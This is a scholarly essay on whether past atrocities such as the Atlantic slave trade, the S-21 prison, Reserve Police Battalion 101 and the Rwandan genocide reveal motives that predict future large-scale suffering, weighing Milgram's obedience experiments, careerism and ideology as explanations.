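# Historical atrocities and institutionalized cruelty as evidence about future suffering

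## What would make past cruelty evidence about future suffering?

Slavery, torture prisons, forced-labour camps and genocides are the main evidence about how people come to cause suffering on a large scale. Historians, psychologists and political scientists mostly study these cases to explain them. Since the 2010s, a small group of philosophers and researchers has also used them to predict whether people, or whatever agents come after people, might one day cause far more suffering than any regime has so far. How useful these cases are for prediction depends on why the perpetrators acted, which is hard to infer from the victims' pain.

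Atlantic slave traders chained their captives below deck for weeks because crowded voyages were more profitable. They meant to sell these people, so each death on the way cost them money. The trade still killed more than 15 million people, according to an estimate in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on what past atrocities imply for the far future.

The prison, S-21, belonged to the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. Its chairman, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, later stood trial before the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC). When reading out its appeal judgement, the ECCC (2012) recalled that the system Duch ran led to the execution of at least 12,272 people, most of whom his staff had systematically tortured. According to the ECCC's *Judgement* (2010), Duch agreed at trial that an overriding purpose of S-21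 was to extract confessions that would expose more networks of traitors.

A captive in a slave ship's hold and a prisoner at S-21 may have suffered about equally. The traders tolerated the pain as a side effect, while the interrogators inflicted it deliberately, as a means to an end. According to the ECCC witness profile *David CHANDLER*, the historian, who spent four years on a book about S-21, thought it likely that the prison preferred what it called "doing politics" (questioning, cajoling, befriending) and that this sometimes worked without torture. So neither the traders' purpose nor the prison's official one required anybody to want suffering for its own sake.

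### Kinds of s-risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses a slightly different definition, in which the amount must be significant relative to the future suffering that one should expect and that people could still influence. Happiness elsewhere does not cancel the suffering, so an event that created 10^25 unhappy beings would count even in a future that already contained 10^35 happy ones.

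In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires an s-risk to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, so he excludes even factory farming. No atrocity in history comes near that scale. Baumann also concedes that ordinary evidence-based methods do not apply straightforwardly to events with no comparable precedent. There is therefore no past frequency from which to estimate the chance of an s-risk, but history may contain smaller instances of the mechanisms that could cause one.

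Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) takes slavery as the precedent because slaveholders, corporal punishment aside, mostly permitted suffering without aiming at it. The guide's future counterpart is a civilisation that forces astronomical numbers of digital minds to do its computing. In an agential s-risk, an agent intends the suffering. For example, a dictator with secure rule and advanced technology might punish rule-breakers out of all proportion. A natural s-risk needs no agent. Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals on many planets would be one, though Baumann would call the risk incidental if settlers from Earth had carried the animals there. Because atrocities have perpetrators, they are evidence about agential and incidental s-risks but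 hardly at all about natural ones.

Writers define agential s-risks differently. A footnote in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes them as those where harm itself is the goal. DiGiovanni also counts harm that one side inflicts as a tactic in a conflict, even if nobody involved wants it for its own sake. The two definitions differ on cases like S-21, where the staff intended the pain but had a further purpose for it. The wider definition is more practical for reading history because records often show that someone meant to hurt others, but much less often show what that person ultimately wanted.

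### Means and ends

Philosophers call a preference instrumental when someone wants a thing as a means to something else, and terminal when they want it for its own sake. One way to tell them apart is to imagine offering the perpetrator the same result without the pain. A plantation owner would have had no reason to refuse a machine that did the work as cheaply, and an interrogator who needed a confession could have accepted one given freely. Someone who believes that the victim deserves to suffer would refuse the offer, because the suffering is the result they want.

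People may want others to suffer for its own sake in at least two ways. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes the sadist, who enjoys inflicting pain, from the fanatic, who may believe that inflicting extreme suffering on wrongdoers is morally good. The fanatic's belief is an extreme version of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this suffering is good in itself. Ideological fanaticism adds absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. Sadists may be easier to bargain with than fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most malevolent people's wants are self-centred and opportunistic, so others could make deals with them, whereas fanatics are more likely to endorse their wish to punish after thinking it over.

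The distinction matters for prediction because instrumental cruelty stops when it is no longer useful, while terminal cruelty may continue. Better technology tends to work against instrumental cruelty by making painless substitutes cheaper. DiGiovanni applies this to the digital workforce. If designers can easily make minds that work without suffering, an s-risk from forced digital labour is unlikely by default, but if they cannot easily do so, some agents will not bother to try. Price is decisive for such agents because, as Baumann puts it, they are either indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to bear the cost of avoiding it. Cheaper substitutes would not deter someone who wants the suffering itself.

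Some instrumental cruelty can last because it keeps creating new reasons to continue. DC-Cam, the Documentation Center of Cambodia, describes how prisoners at S-21 named "accomplices", whom the regime then arrested and tortured until they named others. Each prisoner's interrogation ended with a completed confession, followed by execution, but the prison always had another list of names. The ECCC found that Duch knew much of what he passed to his superiors was fabricated. The confessions remained useful to the party's leaders anyway, because they justified arrests.

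### From past cases to a prediction

The argument from history to future suffering appears in its most explicit form in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Intentional killings, on this argument, are the deaths that best reveal terminal preferences, and terminal preferences best predict future harm, because growing technological control leaves less and less to accident and nature. Deaths from infection and starvation, which hardly anyone wants, have already fallen dramatically since 1800. Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

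1. Past cases reveal the motives of the people who caused the suffering.
2. Those motives persist.
3. Greater power lets agents who have those motives cause more suffering.

The essay supports the claim about motives with a legal comparison: courts treat murder as worse than manslaughter partly because intent is better evidence of what the killer will do next. The comparison is fair, but a hired killer also intends the death and wants only the fee. Intent therefore rules out an accident but doesn't show a terminal preference, meaning a desire for the harm for its own sake. Stronger evidence would be perpetrators who went on hurting people when they gained nothing by it or lost something they valued. Cruelty that rose and fell with its usefulness to the perpetrators would count against a terminal motive, and much of what the ECCC heard about S-21 fits that pattern. Interrogators' notebooks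 contained instructions to beat prisoners so that they talked and did not die. A medical unit kept detainees alive until their confessions were complete.

Sometimes even the intention is disputed, and famines are the hardest case. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine under Stalin, as intentional killing because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It excludes the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and the famines of British India (25 to 30 million) on the grounds that neither government set out to starve people. A historian who concluded that Mao did intend the starvation would count those 30 million deaths as intentional killing too.

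Whether motives persist depends partly on how broadly one describes them. Particular doctrines often fade. By the essay's figures, Ku Klux Klan membership fell from between 3 and 5 million in the 1920s to a few thousand today. The underlying dispositions may last longer. DiGiovanni argues that because pro-retribution sentiments are apparent throughout history, they may not be a fluke, in which case they are relatively likely to continue unless people argue against them. That view would be stronger if the same motive appeared in societies that had little contact with one another, or in people whose surroundings no longer reward it.

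Duch's account of his own staff suggests the opposite. He got permission to recruit around 60 poor, uneducated teenagers and trained them himself, and he told the ECCC that "They became from the gentle to become cruel". If that is right, the institution created the motive for cruelty, and a forecaster should ask whether such institutions will exist again before asking what sort of people will staff them.

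The long-run decline in violence is hard to interpret. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites estimates of 277 to 595 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people in early agricultural societies, compared with homicide rates of 1 to 5 in developed democracies today. People may now want to hurt each other less, or police, courts and custom may restrain people who want to as much as ever. The essay's own view is closer to the second explanation. Only the first would weaken the claim that motives persist.

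Evidence for the claim about power would have to come from comparing cases with similar motives but different amounts of power. The claim would be stronger if harm grew with power in these cases, and weaker if harm levelled off, either because the powerful had satisfied their wish to hurt or because restraints had grown along with their power. Motive may also matter less than the inference assumes. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols did not think their enemies evil and simply wanted an empire, which a superior method of warfare let them take. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone's suffering to be extreme or endless. Both points could be true, since the objection is about what causes atrocities in general and the reply is about the very worst ones.

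Doubts about the three steps compound. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all three together about even odds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Even if past cruelty came from indifference rather than a wish to hurt for its own sake, the same inference leads to incidental s-risks, though it can fail if a cheap, painless substitute is available.

### Where the evidence comes from

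Archives preserve what perpetrators wrote to one another before they had to persuade judges. Duch's notes in the margins of confessions include orders for more torture. Chandler never interviewed Duch and relied heavily on these notes to judge his motives, which he saw as "professional enthusiasm" and a desire to excel. But according to the ECCC summary, Chandler also testified that it would have been suicidal for Duch to put any loud objection in writing. Archives kept under terror therefore can't show reluctance that people were afraid to record.

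Trial records add cross-examination. Duch claimed that letters a divisional commander had addressed to him had reached him through his superior. The ECCC did not believe him, because some of the letters announced prisoners who would arrive that same evening. A court can catch a false story this way, but its record covers only the accused and cannot show how common the same motives were among people who were never prosecuted.

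Perpetrators can describe what no document contains, such as how the work felt and what they told themselves. But they speak in hindsight, and often have a stake in what they say. The Cambodia Daily reported that a former S-21 interrogator testified that "It was Duch who taught us" and that the staff had to be cruel. The interrogator had an obvious reason to blame a superior. Duch accepted the blame, which makes the account more credible, though he in turn said that his own superiors had decided most of the arrests. Testimony given decades later cannot show that people acted for the reasons they now give.

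Datasets that span many countries reduce the risk of building a theory on one prison. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million, and the ten worst account for 68% of those deaths. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total, so any general finding depends heavily on a handful of cases. Death tolls also leave out the suffering of people who survive. The essay gives the example of North Korea. It holds the government responsible for a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far fewer than the worst regimes caused, but most of the country's 26 million people live in poverty and fear, and a network of prison camps uses torture and forced labour.

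Of these sources, only experiments let researchers control the circumstances. They assign volunteers at random to different conditions, such as with or without an authority giving orders, and compare how far each group will go in hurting someone. This can isolate a cause that is hard to separate from many others in an archive. But ethical rules forbid real and lasting injury, so no experiment can show what the same volunteers would do over three years to people they knew they were helping to kill.

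## Do perpetrators simply obey orders?

People on trial for atrocities often say that they were following orders. If that is true, we can learn little from their crimes about what they wanted, and anyone predicting future cruelty should focus more on whoever gives the orders. The best-known evidence for this view comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s.

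### Milgram's experiments

Milgram recruited residents of New Haven, mostly men, for what he told them was a study of how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer played the "teacher". The "learner", who usually sat in a separate room, was an actor posing as another volunteer. The teacher tested the learner on a list of word pairs. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to announce a voltage and press a switch that supposedly gave the learner a shock of that strength. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to move up one switch with each mistake.

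The shocks were fake. In what became the standard version, the learner complained at 150 volts that his heart was bothering him and demanded his release. At 330 volts he screamed, and after that he was silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts in order. He asked the teacher to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was "absolutely essential", and finally, "You have no other choice, you must continue." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

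Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked for a prediction expected just over 0.1% of people to go all the way to 450 volts. In fact 26 of 40 participants (65%) did so, as Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) recount in *Shock Treatment*. But Milgram ran 24 versions of the experiment, and obedience ranged from 0% to 100% across them. The historian Christopher Browning summarises several in a study of German policemen that first appeared in 1992, Browning (2024), *Ordinary Men*:

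| Version | Participants who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Participant only helps while someone else gives the shocks | nearly all |
| Teacher hears the learner but cannot see him | about two-thirds |
| Teacher both sees and hears the learner | 40% |
| Teacher must force the learner's hand onto an electric plate | 30% |
| Fellow participants, really actors, refuse to go on | about 10% |
| Someone without authority gives the orders | none |

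Milgram also let some teachers choose the voltage, and almost all of them consistently chose a minimal shock. When the experimenter was not watching, many teachers secretly gave weaker shocks than he had told them to, though they could not bring themselves to quit openly. Most of these teachers evidently did not want to hurt the learner.

### Why did the volunteers continue?

Milgram thought that people who accept an authority can enter what he called an agentic state. They see themselves as instruments of someone else's will, concentrate on doing the task well, and no longer feel responsible for what it does to others. One of his measurements fits this theory poorly. When he asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the learner, the experimenter and themselves, those who had fully obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to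 themselves, though they may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival account, engaged followership, in which teachers continued because they identified with the experimenter and the science he stood for, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. Their most striking evidence is that teachers almost always refused to go on when the experimenter told them "You have no other choice", the prompt closest to an order. Anyone who heard that prompt had already resisted three others, so Haslam and Reicher helped run a new study in which different participants heard different prompts, and that prompt still worked worst. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Questioning authority* that the most effective prompt was the appeal to what the experiment required.

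In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend the agentic state against this argument. They object that participants in the new study worked online, harmed nobody and faced no real pressure from an authority. They also point out that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth prompt broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time, so people may have been rebelling against the broken promise. Another experiment by Grzyb and colleagues is more damaging to engaged followership, because participants who believed they were helping with a purely commercial marketing test obeyed as much as those who thought the study was scientific.

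Neither theory fits very well with what Milgram's participants said at the time. The actor who played the experimenter interviewed them straight after the sessions and secretly recorded the interviews. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, analysed 91 of these, 46 with people who had gone to 450 volts and 45 with people who had refused. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, gives the figures for the obedient group. At least once, 72% said the learner had not really come to harm. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, which gives Milgram some support. Fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 participants used the word "science" or "scientific".

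Some of the 72% were expressing trust in the experimenter more than disbelief in the shocks. One told him, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". A person who relies on a professor to prevent real injury is very different from a policeman who shoots someone at close range, and this is probably the biggest obstacle to using the experiments as evidence about atrocities. But people who had just pressed the 450-volt switch despite a stranger's screams had an obvious reason to say they never believed the shocks were real.

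Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviews confirm and extend their theory. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) had relied on feedback in which participants said they were happy to have contributed to research. But Milgram collected that feedback after explaining the study's real purpose. The interviews took place closer to the event, so they are better evidence of what participants thought they were doing, although they are still explanations after the fact.

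Recordings of the sessions avoid that problem. In *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, Petrova (2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded 136 recordings to check whether teachers completed the five steps that each shock required: reading the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, pressing the switch and reading out the correct answer. No obedient participant followed the procedure from start to finish. On average, obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who later quit. Obedient participants most often broke the rules by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming, which more or less guaranteed another wrong answer.

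This fits neither theory well. A teacher who cared about the science should have protected the memory test, and one absorbed in carrying out instructions should have followed them. Timing may partly explain the gap between the two groups, because violations rose sharply as the learner's protests grew, and people who quit early missed some of the worst protests.

A recording can't show why the teachers became careless, because stress, forgetfulness, a hurry to finish and a deliberate attempt to drown out the screams could all sound the same. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter, who rarely corrected anyone, created a coercive situation by letting teachers break the rules while still expecting them to give shocks, but this is also a guess about what the teachers felt.

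Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change the teachers' sense of responsibility directly. Half of their 80 Polish participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him, and the other half only tested him. For ethical reasons, the session stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Nine of the 40 who had taught the learner refused to go that far, compared with four of the 40 who had only tested him, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenter needed statistically significantly more prompts with those who had taught (a median of 0.5 against 0). A sense of responsibility may have made them hesitate, but so may having spent a few minutes working with the learner. At least three-quarters of each group still went to 150 volts.

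Many teachers may have continued simply because they dreaded confronting the experimenter. This explanation, which Grzyb and Dolinski attribute to Russell and Künstler, fits more of the evidence. Across Milgram's versions, an average of 54.61% of participants went to the end when stopping meant directly confronting the experimenter, but only 11.25% when it did not. Künstler sorted the versions into these groups decades later, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be. Still, dread of confrontation would help explain why some teachers cheated behind the experimenter's back and why people quit easily once others had refused.

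### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Milgram's volunteers risked little more than embarrassment, and nobody died. Reserve Police Battalion 101 is a better test because its men killed people at point-blank range after their commander had given them a chance to avoid it. The battalion's 500 or so men were mostly middle-aged, working-class reservists from Hamburg. In the summer of 1942 they received orders to massacre Jews, including women and children, at Józefów in occupied Poland. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he passed on the orders and offered to excuse those who were "not up to it". When the first man accepted, Trapp protected him from a furious captain.

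Browning estimates that 80 to 90% of the battalion went on to kill. The other 10 to 20% includes men who refused at once, dropped out of the firing squads later or quietly kept out of the way. Fear of punishment explains very little of the killing. Browning reports that in 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a single case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment that defendants said was inevitable. The men of Battalion 101 also knew that officers who tried to force them to kill could not appeal to Trapp.

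Browning mainly emphasizes conformity. The battalion had to carry out the shootings whether or not any one man took part, so a man who stepped out left the "dirty work" to his comrades. He also risked isolation from them in a hostile country where he had nobody else to turn to. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, which avoided suggesting that they were too good for it. The rest found it easier to shoot than to refuse, even though almost all of them were horrified at first.

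Several of Milgram's results recur in the battalion's history. More men dropped out when they faced the killing directly. They felt hardly any responsibility when they only cleared ghettos and put people on trains to the death camps. When nobody was watching, some disobeyed orders to shoot infants or people in hiding. But Trapp was a much weaker authority than Milgram's experimenter, and he practically invited his men to leave. Browning therefore thinks comradeship mattered more than deference at Józefów, although Trapp was popular and some men may not have wanted to let him down.

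The Harvard scholar Daniel Goldhagen read the same postwar interrogations and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*, a published symposium (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he and Browning agree that large numbers of ordinary Germans took part and that most did so voluntarily. Goldhagen argues that they did so because they shared a long-standing German belief that Jews were dangerous and evil, and so thought the killing was just. He quotes a member of the battalion who said that so many men volunteered for execution squads that some had to stay behind. Others ordered photographs of the killings as souvenirs, which peer pressure doesn't explain, even though it may get a reluctant man to shoot.

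Goldhagen's strongest case is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who set out with them. They killed against orders and with nothing obvious to gain, which is strong evidence that perpetrators wanted the harm itself, whether out of hatred or because they thought the victims deserved it.

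The Helmbrechts case cannot prove Goldhagen's claim that the "vast majority" of Germans would have done the same. Browning's reply relies partly on witnesses who had no reason to excuse the police. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Three of the 13 policemen there always stayed away from the killing of Jews, and no one seemed to bother them about it. The second in command was an enthusiastic killer. Rufeisen had the impression that the men regarded killing Jews as "dirty" and preferred not to discuss it.

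Browning also points to 14 young men from Luxembourg who served in Battalion 101 and had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness recalled that they were present at every action. Their participation would be very good evidence against Goldhagen if it were better documented, but only one witness described their role in any detail. Browning infers the rest from the later accounts of two Luxembourgers, who boasted of other acts of dissent but never claimed to have refused to shoot Jews. Massacres of non-Jewish victims are better documented. In January 1943, reservists from the battalion shot 12 to 15 elderly Poles in the village of Niezdów, then resumed the trip to the cinema that the reprisal had interrupted.

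Much of the disagreement comes down to which statements to believe. Goldhagen rejects testimony that he considers self-serving, including many men's claims that they were reluctant. A suspect talking to a prosecutor about 20 years later certainly has a motive to invent disgust. But a historian who discards professions of reluctance will inevitably find few reluctant killers. The independent witnesses support a mixture of motives, which is closer to Browning's view, with real believers among the men and some who came to enjoy killing. (Goldhagen thinks it odd to doubt that German killers approved of what they did when hardly anyone doubts it of the perpetrators in Rwanda.)

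### Eichmann and the question of belief

The argument about Battalion 101 repeats an older one about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt coined the phrase "the banality of evil" to describe what she saw at his trial in Jerusalem. DW quotes her telling the author Joachim Fest in 1964 that Eichmann was "the typical bureaucrat" and that she didn't think ideology had played a very large role. Milgram drew on Arendt's idea to interpret his experiments.

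In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2014), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth examined Eichmann's life before the trial and challenged the view that his commitment to Nazism was unthinking or banal. Haslam and colleagues recount that other historians have also found zeal and initiative in his work. When Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary, Eichmann challenged him, which a man who only wanted to obey would have had no reason to do. It was also in Eichmann's interest to look like a minor official in court, so his trial was a poor place to judge his convictions. He is therefore a bad example of Arendt's description, though it may still fit many people further down the hierarchy.

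### Careers in the secret police

Bureaucrats can also act out of ambition rather than obedience or belief. In Battalion 101, two men who did not shoot explained that they had civilian careers to return to and did not need to worry about promotion in the police. None of the men who admitted shooting gave career reasons, which is unsurprising because such reasons would have made them look worse.

*Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* studies ambition without relying on confessions. Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of all 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served between 1975 and 1983 in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the abduction, torture and killing of alleged subversives. The army promoted officers or forced them out, and those with poor academy results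 rarely received the advanced training they needed for senior posts. Scharpf and Gläßel predicted that these officers would be the most willing to do work that others avoided.

The data fit that prediction. For an average infantry officer, the estimated chance of serving in Battalion 601 was 2.5% at the top of the graduating class and 9% at the bottom. Members of the unit stayed in the army about 16 months longer than officers with similar academy results and retired at higher ranks. Within the unit, weaker graduates were more likely to start in the department that ran the abductions.

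Even here, the motive is uncertain. Officers could ask to join Battalion 601, but the general staff made the decision, so the figures may partly reflect whom the army wanted. Officers who had trained under earlier military governments were also more likely to serve, and that training may have mattered as well as their career prospects. Most importantly, more than 90% of the weakest graduates never served in the unit. The University of Copenhagen (2026) went too far when, in announcing the researchers' book on the subject, it said that becoming a dictator's henchman is a matter of career fears and has nothing to do with fanaticism or sadism. Class rank measures an officer's prospects, not his beliefs or what he enjoyed. Matthews, who reviewed the book, admired the Argentine data but was less convinced that the findings carry over to Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Gambia, for which the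 researchers had no comparable records.

### What cooperation requires

Ordinary people can cooperate in mass killing without threats and without much hatred. The massacre at Józefów needed leaders who had decided on it, an organisation that could carry it out, and men who found refusing more uncomfortable than taking part. The discomfort of refusing, such as contempt from comrades or, in the Argentine case, a stalled career, could be quite small compared with what the perpetrators did to their victims. Not everyone had to take part. When one man in Battalion 101 stepped out, another did the shooting, though refusal on a large enough scale might stop a ruler.

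This makes leaders' aims more important than most subordinates' private wishes for predicting future suffering. Yet those wishes still affect how much victims suffer. Reluctant participants tend to do less than ordered when they can get away with it, like the teachers who secretly lowered the voltage and the policemen who spared infants. Believers may do more than ordered, as the guards from Helmbrechts did.

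Reluctance can also wear off. Browning found that killing became easier for the men of Battalion 101 with practice, and that many who had been horrified at Józefów later volunteered casually for firing squads. One lieutenant who had at first rushed his men away from a massacre eventually learned to enjoy the killing. In these cases taking part made the men brutal, much as Duch said of the teenagers he trained at S-21. An organisation that starts with reluctant people may therefore not have to overcome their reluctance for long.

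## How much mass killing does ideology explain?

Even if the men in a firing squad are reluctant, someone has to decide on the massacre. Ideology might explain that decision, but fear of disobeying orders can't, because the leaders who make it have nobody above them. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) uses the word "ideology" broadly, for the distinctive political worldview of a person, group or organisation. Other scholars reserve it for a rigid doctrine with a detailed picture of the ideal society. This difference accounts for much of the disagreement about how far ideology explains mass killing (the intentional killing of a very large number of non-combatants).

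### What an ideology can do

An ideology can give people an enemy to fear. Violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, peaked in 2017 with large-scale expulsions and many killings. Leader Maynard cites the administrator of a "Muslim-free" village who called Muslims violent, admitted never having met one, and thanked Facebook for "the true information". People can rarely check claims about national security against their own experience, so they depend on politicians, the media and rumour.

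An ideology can also make killing seem necessary by portraying the victims as dangerous, or deserved by portraying them as guilty. The two justifications often appear together, but only the first stops applying once the victims are harmless.

Shared beliefs also help people coordinate. A mass killing usually requires politicians, soldiers, officials and informers to turn on the same victims at about the same time. If they already agree on who the enemy is, they need fewer orders, and each can expect the others to approve.

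Finally, people with other motives can use an ideology as an excuse. A man who wants his neighbour's land can call the theft self-defence. People who use an ideology this way sometimes come to believe it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that some members of the Nazi party were only moderately antisemitic at first, expressed more extreme views because this helped their careers, and gradually came to believe them.

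Leader Maynard therefore thinks we shouldn't measure the influence of ideology by counting true believers. Social pressure may make non-believers kill, but the ideology determines whom they are pressured to kill. This is a reasonable point, though it makes his theory harder to refute, because both believers and non-believers can then count as evidence for it.

### Valentino's strategic account

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino treats mass killing as something leaders choose because they think it will solve a political or military problem. In a passage that Leader Maynard quotes, he calls it "an instrumental policy" for achieving leaders' most important goals and countering what they see as their most dangerous threats. A regime fighting guerrillas who get food and shelter from villagers, for example, might massacre the villagers to cut off that support, even if its leaders did not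 hate them.

Leader Maynard agrees that mass killing is strategic, but he doubts that circumstances alone can make it look like a good strategy. Mass killing often backfires. When Guatemala's military regime massacred Maya villagers during a left-wing insurgency, many Maya joined the guerrillas. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the 1930s left it badly weakened when Germany invaded a few years later. Leader Maynard argues that in almost any crisis, leaders have at least as good a reason to avoid mass killing as to attempt it, so we still have to explain why some see it as the solution.

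His example is the Ottoman Empire, which set out to destroy its Armenian population in 1915–17, during the First World War. Its leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. But the vast majority of Armenians did not, the government had milder ways to protect itself, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. The comparison is suggestive, although these empires differed in many other ways.

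Leader Maynard lists six "hardline" ideas that make killing civilians look sensible:

- The victims are a threat.
- They are guilty of serious crimes.
- They do not belong to the political community.
- Violence against them is tough and dutiful.
- It will bring great benefits.
- There is no real alternative.

When the dominant politicians have little sympathy for these ideas, he expects them to choose something less extreme almost every time, even in a crisis. This prediction could turn out to be false, which matters because his definition of ideology is so broad that every government has one. To test it, researchers would need evidence from before the killing began, because a government that has already killed thousands of civilians will nearly always say they were dangerous or guilty.

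Valentino and Leader Maynard disagree less than this contrast suggests. Valentino's definition refers to threats as leaders see them, and he accepts that radical communist programmes and racist or nationalist beliefs can give leaders goals that mass killing would serve. Leader Maynard counts him as a forerunner. Leader Maynard's main opponents are stricter rationalists, who think a given crisis would give any regime much the same incentive for mass killing, whatever its beliefs.

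Their agreement may matter more for predicting future suffering. If leaders kill because they think it will make them safer, the killing is instrumental, even when the danger is imaginary. Leader Maynard says this even of the Nazis, who believed in a Jewish world conspiracy and thought they were protecting their state and community from it. This adds to doubts that intentional killings reveal terminal preferences. Some killings may still reveal them, because one of the six hardline ideas is guilt, and people who believe the victims are guilty can come to want to punish them for its own sake.

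### Rwanda

Rwanda is a useful test because researchers have interviewed many of the killers and measured where one source of propaganda could reach. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. The president, a member of the Hutu majority, signed a peace agreement with the rebels in 1993. In April 1994 his plane was shot down, and within days Hutu extremists had taken over the government and begun a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. By the time the RPF defeated them in late July, soldiers, militias and civilians had killed between 500,000 and 1 million people.

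On a strategic reading, a faction about to lose power attacked the group it associated with its enemy. The RPF was a real threat, but killing Tutsi farmers and their children, who posed none, made sense as defence only to someone who already thought of all Tutsis as accomplices of the rebels. The killing also failed to save the regime. The leaders' decision therefore fits Leader Maynard's account well, but this does not explain why hundreds of thousands of other people took part.

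The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced. He found that local people had mobilised most of them, as Danning (2018) reports in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* Other fieldwork is consistent with this. Omar McDoom found that killers often came from the same neighbourhoods and households, and concluded that peer pressure was the main reason they took part. In the commune, or district, of Maraba, the killing began nearly two weeks after the president's death but only a day after his successor visited. Within four days, most of the local Tutsis were dead.

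Some participants wanted loot. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, quotes one killer who found the work more productive than raising crops, and another who cared mainly about the cattle and sheet metal they could take. Others, unlike the policemen of Battalion 101, had good reason to fear refusing. The army and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the new government. Few of these people sound like fanatics. Still, the government's ideology allowed looters to rob Tutsis without punishment and made it dangerous to refuse to attack them.

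Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure the effect of propaganda directly. Hutu hardliners had founded a popular radio station, RTLM, in 1993. During the genocide its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches, presented killing them as self-defence, and made clear that the government would not punish it.

Rwanda is very hilly, and a hill between a village and the transmitter could block the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same commune, adjusting for their distance from the transmitter and for their own altitude and terrain. The remaining differences in reception were close to random. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by other civilians.

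Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by an estimated 62 to 69% compared with no reception. More people also joined militias in villages within ten kilometres of places with good reception, perhaps because militia members recruited their neighbours. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread among other civilians. He attributed about 51,000 participants to the station, or 10% of the total. For militias alone, he attributed about 22,000, more than a quarter of the people prosecuted for organised violence. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a government station with much less extreme content, had no significant effect, so the results probably do not just reflect radio access.

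Danning, who worked for a free-speech foundation, objected that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the 1991 census 34% of households owned a radio, yet by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at work, and one militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model correctly identified which of two random villages had more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it.

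If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would tend to understate the station's influence, so Danning's first objection may imply a larger effect, not the smaller one Danning intends. The comparison would overstate the influence only if errors about who heard the broadcasts were correlated with violence. Danning suggests that these errors could be systematic, because the terrain that affects reception may also have affected where people chose to live.

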